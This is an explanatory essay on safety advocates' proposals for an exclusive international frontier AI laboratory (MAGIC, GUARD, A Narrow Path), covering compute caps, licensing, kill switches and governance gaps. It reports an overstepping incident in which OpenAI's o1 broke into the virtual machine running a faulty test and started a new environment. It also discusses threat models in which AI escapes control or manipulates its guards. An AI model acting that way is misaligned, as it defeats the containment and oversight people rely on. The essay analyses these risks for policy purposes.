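# Safety advocates' proposals for a single joint frontier AI project

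## What is a single joint frontier AI project, and why propose one?

A single joint frontier AI project is a proposed international body that several governments would set up and oversee to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence. Those governments would forbid everyone else to build AI above a set level. The best-known designs are the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) and the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD). Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC in October 2023. *A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published a year later, proposes GUARD as a laboratory. Most supporters of a joint project come from the AI safety movement, whose researchers and campaigners think that advanced AI could escape human control and, at worst, kill everyone.

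### Frontier AI, AGI and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The frontier moves quickly. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues observed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that the previous year's frontier models had already become outdated and widely available.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all of it. Definitions of both terms vary. The technology investor Ian Hogarth (2023), in the *Financial Times* essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, expects AGI to generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task a human can. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, acknowledge that AGI has no unified definition and that some people use the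 term for superintelligence. The futurist David Wood, writing as dw2 (2025) in *The Oligarch Control Problem*, says that AGI matches or beats nearly every individual person, while superintelligence outperforms the combined abilities of humanity. Miotti (2025), in *The AI Ban We Need*, requires only that superintelligence outperform humans across all cognitive tasks.

These differences matter once a law depends on them. Until a system exists, nobody can test whether it matches nearly every human, so proposals to forbid dangerous AI tend to rely instead on computation, which officials can count in advance.

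A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly as the developer's computers process enormous amounts of data. The arithmetic this takes is counted in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second. A data centre that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second and trains a model for a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, uses 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Hogarth, the computation used in training grew by a factor of one hundred million over the decade to 2023.

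*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why this measure appeals to regulators. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects. A large training run takes thousands of them and a great deal of electricity, so inspectors can find it. Sellers can refuse chips to a buyer, and a few firms dominate the key steps of making them. A government can therefore set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which it restricts or forbids training. But a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. Some of that fall comes from better algorithms, which let developers train an equally capable model later with less compute, below the original threshold.

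In late 2026, a handful of private companies build frontier AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all American, make the strongest models, and the best Chinese developers are some months behind. The companies have more capable models than the ones they sell. The mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) notes in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?* that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, with an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than its public one. The companies also discuss superintelligence as a practical matter. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how smart it gets, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

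### Three meanings of "CERN for AI"

Advocates often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. People use the phrase for at least three different proposals, so it doesn't make clear which one they mean.

Proposals for a joint project take three forms. An exclusive project would train frontier AI while the law forbade everyone else from doing so. The other two would leave companies free to continue. A joint laboratory would train frontier AI with public money and compete with the companies, while a shared institute for safety research would mostly study the companies' models and need not train frontier models itself.

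Two early papers by large groups of governance researchers show how loosely these ideas were connected. In July 2023 Ho and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, outlined four possible international institutions. Two would build no AI: a commission to establish the scientific facts about risk, modelled on the UN's climate panel, and an organisation to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance. The other two come closer to a joint project. A "Frontier AI Collaborative" would buy or develop cutting-edge AI in partnership with industry and give countries access to it, partly as a reward for accepting regulation. An "AI Safety Project" would bring together leading researchers, supply them with computing power, and negotiate access to companies' models. None of the four would have a monopoly. Ho and colleagues compare the AI Safety Project to CERN, while one of their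 models for the Collaborative is Gavi, the alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries.

They were lukewarm about both. The Collaborative would have to spread powerful technology among its members without spreading the dangerous parts, and they could not say whether anyone can do this. The Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where the risky work happens, and companies might refuse it access to their models.

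In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues instead divided the idea by purpose. Their "CERN for Frontier AI" would train frontier models safely and for wide benefit, a "CERN for AI for Good" would work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, and a "CERN for AI Safety" would study how to understand and control AI systems. This division leaves open whether companies may keep competing, because a CERN for Frontier AI could be one laboratory among many or the only one.

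Their case for such a project rests on legitimacy and safety. They argue that a company lacks the legitimacy to make decisions affecting all of humanity, and that an international body with representative, democratically accountable members would come closer to having it. Concentrating frontier development might also make it easier to secure, if each extra developer adds large risks, and the project could stop whenever a member country raised a serious concern. They don't commit to the safety argument, since several groups trying different approaches might learn faster. They also warn that such a body could be among the most radical expansions of international organisations' power in history, and that in the worst case it could help an oppressive or illegitimate government monopolise AI. They find it far from clear that any existing proposal handles governance satisfactorily.

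Politicians have used the phrase even more loosely. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called her InvestAI scheme "akin to a CERN for AI", according to Techzine's *EU launches InvestAI*. But the scheme is an investment programme that includes a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large computing centres (European Commission, *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, 2025). Von der Leyen intended these centres for companies as well as scientists. Koukoulopoulos instead wants publicly funded frontier AI for academic research, and accepts that it could not stop private companies from pursuing the same results.

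The confusion makes it harder to tell who supports which proposal. Chatham House, a London policy institute, describes a CERN for AI as a safety research body that would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies to share information about them. It names Hogarth among the supporters. But in 2023 Hogarth had described a facility that would be the only place where building such AI was legal. Support for a CERN for AI is therefore weak evidence of support for an exclusive project, and it helps to check what each proposal would mean for other laboratories.

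### How many organisations may build superintelligence?

In November 2024 Wood sorted the options by exactly that test on his blog, dw2. He set out four choices, which differ in how many organisations the law would allow to pursue superintelligence:

1. "Be careful." Many organisations pursue it, and everyone urges them to put far more effort into safety.
2. "Restrict." Only one organisation in the world may do work that could lead to it.
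3. "Pause superintelligence." Nobody may take certain listed steps towards it until people know how to make it safe.
4. "Pause all new AI." Nobody may improve the underlying capabilities of AI until it is clear that the improvements will not lead to superintelligence.

The exclusive project is "Restrict", by which Wood means a single global body, not a company that has beaten its rivals. MAGIC fits this imperfectly because it would be the only body allowed to do any training above a compute threshold, so its monopoly would begin well short of superintelligence.

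The main problem with "Be careful" is racing, in which developers cut care or time for safety because they fear a rival will get ahead. Wood expects at least some companies or armed forces to do this, and the careful ones then lose. Each stricter choice faces two objections that he takes seriously. It needs a degree of lasting global cooperation that looks impossible, and it may hold back AI that could cure cancer or slow climate change. He replies that powerful countries, which must include both the United States and China, gain nothing by winning a suicidal race, and that a treaty could promise them a share of the benefits from safer AI.

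The usual argument for allowing one developer instead of none is that a pause may hold while only a few countries can train models more advanced than today's, but hardware and methods will improve, and eventually some rogue group will be able to build superintelligence. On this view, it would be better for a carefully chosen team to build it first, with the world's leading safety researchers observing.

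Wood is unconvinced, because a team with no rivals can still lose control of what it builds. He also thinks a pause could last longer than its critics expect, because narrow AI tools would help inspectors spot secret projects and fewer people would want to build superintelligence once they understood the risk. He would start with "Pause superintelligence" (his example is the first phase of *A Narrow Path*) and move to "Restrict" only if the science of predicting what an AI can do went well. If it went badly, he would pause all new AI. Someone can therefore oppose a single developer now and still favour one later.

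### How the idea reached safety advocates

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, with medicine in mind. He argued that companies such as Google and Facebook were doing too little because some problems were too complex for any one laboratory and not profitable enough to interest large firms. He revived the proposal in April 2023 with safety as the aim, and he and Anka Reuel called for a neutral, non-profit international agency for AI, but he did not ask for a monopoly.

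Hogarth did, in the same month. He had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and wrote as an alarmed insider. By his count, the only start-up pursuing AGI in 2012, DeepMind, had raised $23 million, while by 2023 at least eight organisations had raised a combined $20 billion. Few of their staff worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His 2021 survey of the field had found that about 2 per cent did at DeepMind and 7 per cent at OpenAI. He also wrote that it felt "deeply wrong" that a small group of private companies could make choices affecting every life on Earth without democratic oversight.

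Hogarth proposed "The Island" as a thought experiment. Experts would work on "God-like AI", his name for superintelligence, in a highly secure facility disconnected from outside networks. They could release a system for commercial use only after proving it safe. All other attempts to build God-like AI would be illegal. Hogarth cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research, although CERN has never had a legal monopoly on particle physics. He later chaired the British government's AI Safety Institute.

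Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent AI researchers, lent authority to the wider idea. He co-wrote papers with both Ho and Sastry, and Sastry and colleagues cite him for the argument that private companies lack the legitimacy to make decisions for humanity. In the autumn of 2023, Marcus welcomed Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as allies after they called for licensing, audits and international governance. None of this is an endorsement of a single developer.

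That step came in October 2023 with the MAGIC paper. Hausenloy and colleagues said their proposal went further than others for international research institutions because it called for an immediate restriction on all advanced AI development outside the proposed institution. At the time, Miotti worked at Conjecture, an AI safety company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded in March 2022. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a community that released what were then the largest open-source language models, so two of Conjecture's three founders had greatly changed their views on who should have access to AI.

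Miotti later founded ControlAI, a non-profit that drafts bills, briefs lawmakers and runs public campaigns in Britain and the United States. Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now ControlAI's US director, according to the encyclopedia entry *Connor Leahy*. In *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, Miotti (signing as Andrea, 2026) counted 279 lawmakers briefed by March 2026. The group's immediate demand has since changed, and in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) asks governments to prohibit superintelligence.

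### The puzzle

Campaigners often call the companies that build frontier AI "Big Tech", a label that fits Google and Microsoft and that they commonly extend to OpenAI and Anthropic. One of their complaints is about concentration of power, where a few people control a capability that others cannot check or match. Hausenloy and colleagues start by noting that "a handful of U.S.-based AI companies" lead the field. They criticise those companies for working behind closed doors and propose a monopoly as the remedy. An opinion article for TIME in the same year presented MAGIC as the world's only advanced AI facility. According to a passage from the article quoted in the forum post *We can prevent AI disaster like we prevented nuclear*, MAGIC would take AGI "out of the hands of private firms".

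People who object that a few companies control AI are thus proposing that a single body control it. This makes things worse if the problem is how few developers there are, but it might be an improvement if the problem is that the companies race one another or that voters can't remove the people in charge. In that case, advocates still have to explain who could check a body that nobody else is allowed to match.

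## How would the Multinational AGI Consortium work?

Most of MAGIC's design follows from the argument that examining a model only after training is too late. Many 2023 proposals for regulating AI relied on auditors to do this, but Hausenloy and colleagues think a model's abilities may improve rapidly during training. They want governments to be able to ban dangerous AI before anyone has built it, as governments can with biological weapons. Someone would therefore have to monitor each advanced model throughout its training and abort the run at any sign of a dangerous ability. They conclude that a single facility must do all such training and that everyone else must stop.

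Conjecture, Miotti's employer, had made a fuller case against late testing three months earlier in *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023). Testers mostly prompt a model in different ways and see what it does, so they can miss abilities that their prompts don't reveal. And once a model exists, forbidding its sale doesn't remove the danger, because the company can still use it internally or release it in another country, and somebody can leak or steal the weights.

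These are good reasons to intervene early, but they don't justify a monopoly. Conjecture itself advised the British government to test models at checkpoints (copies saved partway through training), make companies register large runs in advance, and halt a run if the model failed. Inspectors could do all of that at several companies at once. The stronger argument for a monopoly concerns competition, and Hausenloy and colleagues make it only when discussing safer designs.

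### The legal monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Its exclusivity would rest on two limits taken from Conjecture's paper. Countries would closely monitor and regularly audit any training run on their territory above the lower "Frontier Threshold", and would impose strict reporting requirements. Training above the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal for everyone except MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ FLOP for the higher threshold and give no figure for the lower one.

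Miotti later described 10²⁴ FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT, so the law would have limited companies to models about as large as those they were already selling. Most AI is far smaller, and narrow systems that read medical scans or detect fraud would have been unaffected. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that governments chose higher thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" only above 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's executive order only required developers to report runs above 10²⁶. The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times MAGIC's limit.

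Cloud providers, which rent out computing power and work with almost all AI companies, would provide the first layer of enforcement. Member governments would order them to block any training run above the limit, and would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because providers already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons. That is less reassuring when the provider is also the developer, as with Google.

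A developer could also buy its own chips, so the second layer covers hardware. In 2023 most companies anywhere could buy AI accelerators, the specialised chips used for training, and nobody kept track of them. Lennart Heim, who studies the governance of computing power, estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the number to grow as chips improved and became cheaper. They proposed that members keep a directory of chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed outside the agreement or broke it. Members would also withhold chip designs and chipmaking equipment, so that those countries couldn't easily make their own.

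Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their limit over time, because better algorithms would make a fixed one outdated. But as the limit fell, it would apply to more ordinary developers, making it harder to keep the promise to leave most AI work alone. In one version of the plan, MAGIC would run a "compute bank", giving outsiders remote access to its computers and monitoring how they used them.

Miotti's TIME article on MAGIC, *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, compared the monopoly to the rules on lethal pathogens. Governments ban research on engineering these pathogens or confine it to laboratories with very high biosafety levels. The comparison doesn't support a monopoly, because many such laboratories exist and the rules amount to strict licensing.

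### Proof first, then growth

MAGIC would build advanced AI as safely as possible, however long that took. Hausenloy and colleagues object to "black-box" models, whose developers can't explain how they work or predict what they will be able to do. MAGIC would begin by experimenting with the largest models of the day, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. Its researchers would adjust the designs to make them easier to understand and to put firm limits on what they could do. The first goal would be a model that was no more capable than existing ones but provably safe. MAGIC would build more capable models only after reaching that goal, and would do so slowly. If a proof failed, it would stop and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

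Hausenloy and colleagues mention two lines of research that might lead to safer designs. "Cognitive emulation", which Conjecture was pursuing, tries to build systems with predictable limits by imitating human thought processes. The "open agency" model keeps an AI's picture of the world separate from the part that plans and acts. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they lack substantial evidence for safer designs. They argue that such designs are possible in principle, since humans are human-level systems and don't automatically cause human extinction. That argument gives little support to a project that may go on to build systems much more capable than humans.

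The argument about competition is that safer designs carry a "safety tax", meaning they can't match the capability and profitability of a black box with internet access and more computing power. Companies that compete for customers will therefore choose the black box. If the law forbids that competition, there is time to develop a slower, safer design. Unlike the argument about early testing, this one explains why MAGIC would need a monopoly, provided that a safer design is possible.

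However, nobody can yet supply this proof. *Taking control* (Miotti 2025), the revised version of a 2023 policy paper by Miotti and Akash Wasil, concedes that experts do not know how to show that an advanced AI is safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) notes that many developers consider provably safe AI intractable. Taken literally, the rule would keep MAGIC at its first step indefinitely. Someone who mainly fears extinction could accept that, but member governments would have joined partly for the benefits of the later steps, so they would have a reason to settle for less than proof. *Taking control* already includes a softer standard, which would let MAGIC proceed on "compelling affirmative evidence" of safety.

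MAGIC would also have no fixed limit on the size of the models it trains. The only condition for training a larger model would be a judgement that the last one was safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar plan by Tolga Bilge for a Joint AI Safety Laboratory, which would be the only body allowed to train models above 10²³ FLOP. Bilge's plan also sets a limit of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP that nobody, including the laboratory, may exceed.

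### Secrecy and a neutral site

MAGIC would be among the most secure facilities on Earth. Hausenloy and colleagues want its computers cut off from outside networks and its buildings guarded, with biometric locks and video surveillance. Scientists would work in separate compartments, so that few people knew a whole project. They would undergo background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", and anyone who revealed classified information could go to prison. Non-compete clauses would stop them from doing similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest locating MAGIC in a country like Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable position and good relations with both the United States and China.

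One reason for secrecy is that safety research can be dangerous. If MAGIC's researchers learned to get the same abilities out of a smaller black-box model, anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can keep secrets. The project hid the atomic bomb from the public more successfully than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb. They still had to build the factories and produce the plutonium, whereas a spy who copied an AI model's weights would have the finished model.

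Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that a single secretive institution might be inefficient, and that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. Researchers also wouldn't need to move to one place, since they can do much of the work remotely. As a fallback, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would keep the legal monopoly but give up the single secure site, and model weights could leak from any of the extra sites. It could also give MAGIC some internal criticism if the laboratories were free to examine one another's work, but the proposal doesn't discuss this.

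### What members would get

MAGIC would be based on an international treaty. The United States and China might champion it together with a first group of supporters, who would have to make credible promises early on that every other country could take part. Small and developing countries have little influence over technology companies today, and Hausenloy and colleagues expect these countries to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous AI. Membership would give them a say in AI's development and a share of its benefits.

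The first benefits would be scientific discoveries, which MAGIC could share with each additional country at almost no cost. It would begin with narrow systems for single scientific problems, such as curing cancer, and move to general-purpose AI later. This differs from the plan to start from GPT-4, and Hausenloy and colleagues don't explain how the two fit together. Companies could also largely continue this narrow work under the compute limit. Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, the protein-structure model that the proposal uses as an example.

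General-purpose systems could eventually automate much of the work people are paid to do, and members would then have to divide very large profits. Hausenloy and colleagues call for a mechanism to do this fairly but don't describe one. One of their precedents is TRIPS, the world trade agreement on intellectual property, which they credit with helping poorer countries obtain medicines. TRIPS is an awkward precedent because it also requires countries to protect drug patents, and poorer countries had to campaign to make its exceptions usable.

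MAGIC's advocates acknowledge that wide membership conflicts with security, because every country with access to the research could leak it. As a compromise, they propose broad participation in the ban but limited participation in the most advanced research. MAGIC would choose scientists for their expertise, after checks for security risks and conflicts of interest, with as much international balance as possible. The advocates think countries would still join without access to the research, for the economic benefits and greater safety. Those countries would give up the right to build frontier AI while a laboratory whose work they couldn't inspect continued to build it.

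### What *Taking control* adds

Miotti and Wasil wrote the first version of *Taking control* for the AI safety summit that Britain held in November 2023. The paper gives MAGIC regulatory powers as well as a laboratory. MAGIC would cap compute worldwide at a "moratorium threshold", initially 10²⁴ FLOP, which only MAGIC could exceed. It would also set a lower "danger threshold" and would not regulate anything below it. A company between the two thresholds would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. The original plan required only monitoring, reports and audits in this range.

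Miotti calls this requirement "gating critical experiments" and offers it in response to the voluntary policies of companies such as Anthropic, which test their models for dangerous abilities as they scale up. Miotti objects that such policies treat a model as safe until a test shows otherwise. Under gating, the developer would have to supply evidence of safety before building the system. It might have to show that it understands how the model reaches conclusions, that the model can't deceive people of its own accord, or that overcoming its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. These are only illustrations, since nobody knows how to meet most of them.

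Miotti suggests borrowing from nuclear safety, where regulators set a numerical limit on risk and the operator has to show that a plant stays within it. Nuclear engineers can estimate that risk partly from the known failure rates of pumps and valves. AI developers have no comparable record of how often models deceive their makers. A strict regulator would therefore probably have to refuse everything in the middle band, and a lenient one would be accepting guesses.

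The other addition is an emergency shutdown power, or "kill switch". Regulators would monitor AI development for signs of catastrophe, an alarm system would carry warnings quickly to MAGIC and to governments, and officials would then stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. Officials would also hold drills every few months. In one of Miotti's examples, they pretend that a new way of prompting ChatGPT lets users commit serious cyberattacks, and work with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. This is among the more practical ideas in the plan, because a single country could start the drills without waiting for a treaty. But the examples all concern companies, and Miotti doesn't explain who would order a shutdown if the emergency began inside MAGIC, which would maintain the system.

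### Getting there

Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave out political feasibility and the laws needed to enforce the ban. They offer only a rough sequence in which the United States and a few other countries ban large training runs at home and then turn their bans into a treaty. Miotti gives a timetable in which one major country would cap computation and build a kill switch, a second summit, six months after the British one, would consider a treaty, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. Countries that refused would face sanctions and lose access to advanced chips. The year ended in November 2024 without a treaty. In November 2025, Miotti wrote in TIME again, arguing for a ban on superintelligence.

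Miotti also cites opinion polls as strong support for the proposals. In a British poll that ControlAI commissioned, 78 per cent favoured a "global watchdog" to regulate powerful AI, and in an American poll 82 per cent wanted to slow AI development. These results suggest public support for regulation, but they don't show that people want one organisation to have the sole right to build AGI, which is a different role from a watchdog's.

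### Who would be in charge?

The MAGIC paper says almost nothing about how the consortium would be governed. Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule for the member states. They don't say who would appoint MAGIC's leaders or how anyone could remove them, and they name no court or outside body that a member could appeal to. They also don't say who would decide that a model was safe enough to enlarge. This last omission is serious because the plan's safety depends on someone making that decision well and being able to say no.

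*Taking control* gives the decision to "MAGIC researchers and world leaders". Miotti calls this democratic oversight but doesn't say which leaders would take part or what would happen if they disagreed. MAGIC would also set the limit above which it has a monopoly, certify the regulators who supervise companies below that limit, and develop the tests of whether powerful AI is safe. An organisation with all these jobs could block a potential rival by lowering the limit.

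The companion draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would spread power a little more widely. Miotti and Wasil would have member states meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute limits. But they would also have a future international agency adjust those limits, and they include no rule for settling disagreements between the agency and the member states. The agency could lift the moratorium if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build AGI and superintelligence safely. Governments would negotiate the agency's structure after signing the treaty. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, and any member could leave on six months' notice by citing extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests.

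The draft also forbids anyone to develop, possess or use a system above the upper limit, with no exception for a joint laboratory. A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps* thought an exception would be a very bad idea, arguing that an AI too dangerous for OpenAI to build is also too dangerous for MAGIC.

Finke also warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any one of the states that set it up, which gives each of them a reason not to create it. For a treaty that limits computation, Finke suggests that a new organisation should propose the conditions for relaxing the limits and that member governments should have to agree to them. Separating these roles would also suit MAGIC, because its researchers would otherwise help judge whether they may continue.

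The MAGIC proposal doesn't specify whether a training run would stop or continue if members disagreed about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) shows that a decision rule can be short. Under that agreement, the United States and China would initially form an executive council, which could take new measures only by consensus. A technical body could act quickly, but either country could veto its decisions. If the two countries disagreed, the existing limits would stay in place.

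## What does ControlAI's A Narrow Path propose?

Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport wrote *A Narrow Path* for ControlAI, which published it in October 2024. Two of them had already proposed joint laboratories, Miotti in the MAGIC paper, which he co-wrote, and Bilge in a treaty that would create the Joint AI Safety Laboratory. Under *A Narrow Path*, countries would first restrict dangerous AI at home. They would later create a joint laboratory, GUARD, as one of the international bodies meant to make those restrictions last.

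The plan has three phases. In Phase 0 (Safety), countries would immediately pass laws and create institutions to block the development of superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1 (Stability), international institutions would prevent rivalry between countries or the actions of a rogue group from causing those measures to collapse. In Phase 2 (Flourishing), scientists would learn to build "transformative AI", which could bring large economic and scientific gains while remaining a tool under human control.

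Miotti explained the choice of 20 years in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He and his co-authors think superintelligence could arrive within three to fifteen years. The lower figure roughly matches a forecast by Sam Altman, and the higher one allows for the possibility that building ever larger models stops working so well. They chose 20 years partly because a definite number let them ask whether a set of measures would hold for that long, instead of whether each would help a little. Governments also take a long time to build institutions, although Miotti thinks a fast effort could complete all the groundwork, including the science, in less than 20 years.

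ControlAI also posted the plan on LessWrong, a forum used by many people who work on AI safety. One commenter checked the factual claims in the introduction and found good support for about half. The plan cited an article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test, for instance, to support its claim that people can create AI to rival humanity. The commenter thought this claim was probably true anyway.

### The safety conditions of Phase 0

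Wood's blog, dw2, lists the main restrictions in A Narrow Path. Countries would prohibit AI that can break out of its environment and AI that improves other AI at machine speed. Developers could deploy a system only with a valid safety justification. A licensing regime would limit how generally intelligent AI could become, with separate licences for training, computing power and applications.

National regulators with some independence from politicians would enforce all this. They could stop a training run, revoke a licence or, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. In an emergency they could call on the developer or the cloud provider to shut a model down. A LessWrong commenter worried that companies would hesitate because a shutdown would cost them money, and suggested letting the regulator shut models down directly and letting companies sue if it did so needlessly.

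The rule about breaking out matters because an AI that can leave its environment can escape every other limit. Miotti's example is from September 2024, when OpenAI tested its o1 model on a faulty hacking exercise. The model gained access to the virtual machine running the exercise, started a new environment and solved the problem there. It crossed one boundary but did not leave the server. People disagree about whether this counts as breaking out, and Miotti would let outside inspectors decide such cases. A developer who found that a model could break out would have to remove or contain that ability, or give up the model.

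Miotti calls an AI "unbounded" if its developer can't say in advance what it will and won't be able to do. A program that looks for cancer in medical images is easy to bound, since it was trained only on scans and can't run code. Bounding a general-purpose system is much harder. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that it is possible in principle but that nobody has done it. The developer would have to deal with each dangerous ability separately, perhaps by showing that a model's training data contained no chemistry and so the model couldn't help anyone make a chemical weapon. If regulators applied this standard strictly, few of today's general-purpose models would pass.

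### How much do "found systems" cover?

The condition that AIs must not improve other AIs drew the most argument on LessWrong. Miotti fears that AIs improving themselves or their successors at machine speed would soon advance beyond human oversight and any limits people had set. But programmers routinely use software to improve software, so A Narrow Path coins the term "found systems" to limit the rule's scope. Engineers write ordinary programs line by line, whereas a mathematical optimisation process finds a language model's weights during training. The rule would apply only when one found system improves another.

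Under this rule, OpenAI could not have used GPT-4 to help considerably in developing GPT-5. People could still improve AI themselves, and hand-written code could still optimise other hand-written code. A company could have an AI transcribe a meeting about its next model. Nvidia could also keep using AI to design chips, even though better chips make larger training runs possible. Miotti would leave borderline cases to the courts.

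One LessWrong commenter thought the condition wasn't worth including because it would prevent few additional dangers, and any version strong enough to be useful would be too unpopular to pass. ControlAI replied that the definition of found systems excludes most innocuous software, which makes the policy much less burdensome. Someone then asked whether the term covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system, but ControlAI did not answer in the discussion.

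The term "found system" covers ChatGPT, which Miotti used as an example. The law would forbid only using ChatGPT to improve other found systems, so a novelist or an accountant could go on using it. The burden would therefore fall mostly on AI developers, and it would be heavy. Miotti noted in 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their models to speed up their engineers' work, and both companies rely on this far more now.

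### Computing power and better algorithms

The licences would depend partly on compute thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and co-authors also considered counting a model's weights, but preferred to measure the computation used in training because officials can monitor it more easily. In a separate policy brief, ControlAI proposes requiring a licence to train models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Applicants would have to submit a detailed plan for reducing the risks. That threshold is ten times the level at which MAGIC's monopoly would begin, and a company could exceed it with permission.

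*A Narrow Path* would also cap the computing power of each data centre. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where experts estimate a country's "breakout time", the time it would need to build a bomb if it abandoned its commitments. If the law limited data centres to 10¹⁸ operations a second (an illustrative figure, not one from the plan), one of them would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. A developer who wanted to go faster would have to smuggle in more chips or connect several sites, and inspectors would have time to notice. Miotti expects training across many sites to be inefficient, because data moves much more slowly between distant computers than between neighbouring ones.

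A cap on hardware does little to stop algorithms from improving, which one LessWrong commenter called the plan's primary weakness. ControlAI did not respond to this point in the discussion, but Miotti acknowledged the problem in the interview. Models such as o1 also become more capable by computing for longer when they answer a question, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

Miotti's remedy is to test AI against human remote workers on the same tasks. Regulators would treat a model that outperformed the workers as though it had crossed the compute threshold, even if its training had used far less computation. This would help with models that regulators know about, but it would do little about a small laboratory that secretly trains a capable model below the threshold. The results may also be unreliable, since Scholefield and colleagues note that rewording a prompt can significantly change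 a model's score.

### The Commission and GUARD

A country that restrains its own developers will worry that others are racing ahead. Phase 1 is meant to ease that worry, and its institutions include an inspectorate and a laboratory.

The inspectorate, the International AI Safety Commission, would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would track stocks of computing power, check that countries enforced the safety conditions and ran their own licensing systems, and help them monitor one another. At first, its inspectors could visit data centres. Later, chips might contain mechanisms that check whether a training run has a valid licence and measure how much computation it uses.

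The podcast's host, Gus Docker, said that many people would find such control over what everyone on Earth may build unacceptably authoritarian. Miotti replied that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in their backyard either, and most people are glad of that. He also argued that delay would lead to more surveillance. As long as dangerous AI needs large data centres, governments can watch those and leave private homes alone. If it spread to every household, they could prevent its misuse only by watching people's homes. This is a good reason to act early, but better algorithms would weaken it, because they reduce the need for large data centres.

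GUARD would be the laboratory that carries out some of the riskiest and potentially most useful AI research, including work too advanced for private companies to do legally, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. Countries that might otherwise compete to build powerful AI would build it together, but GUARD would have to stop short of superintelligence. Miotti imagines something like a much more powerful AlphaFold that covers most of chemistry and biology and has no aims of its own.

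Once GUARD had proved a system safe, the countries that had signed the agreement could use it to solve scientific problems and automate some kinds of work. Docker asked whether a country like Nigeria, which might expect to grow faster outside the agreement, could count on receiving these benefits. Miotti conceded that much of GUARD's work would be dangerous in the wrong hands, since a system that designs medicines could also help design a pathogen. Some results might therefore go only to member governments. Nigeria would give up the right to develop the most advanced AI in return for whatever GUARD judged safe to release.

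Miotti also presents GUARD as a safeguard against concentration of power. Whoever controls transformative AI could automate much of the economy and gain enormous economic and military power. Miotti argues that a joint project credibly committed to sharing the benefits would prevent any single country or company from keeping them for itself. But countries can share the benefits of a system without sharing control of it, and Miotti did not discuss in the interview who would run GUARD or who could stop it.

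Wood raises a different problem when answering questions about the plan on dw2. Secure biological laboratories have a long history of leaks, and a sufficiently powerful AI might escape by manipulating its guards. He would rather forbid some experiments until it is clear they are safe. That objection applies to GUARD despite its limited purpose, because its researchers might not know in advance which experiment would produce something they couldn't contain.

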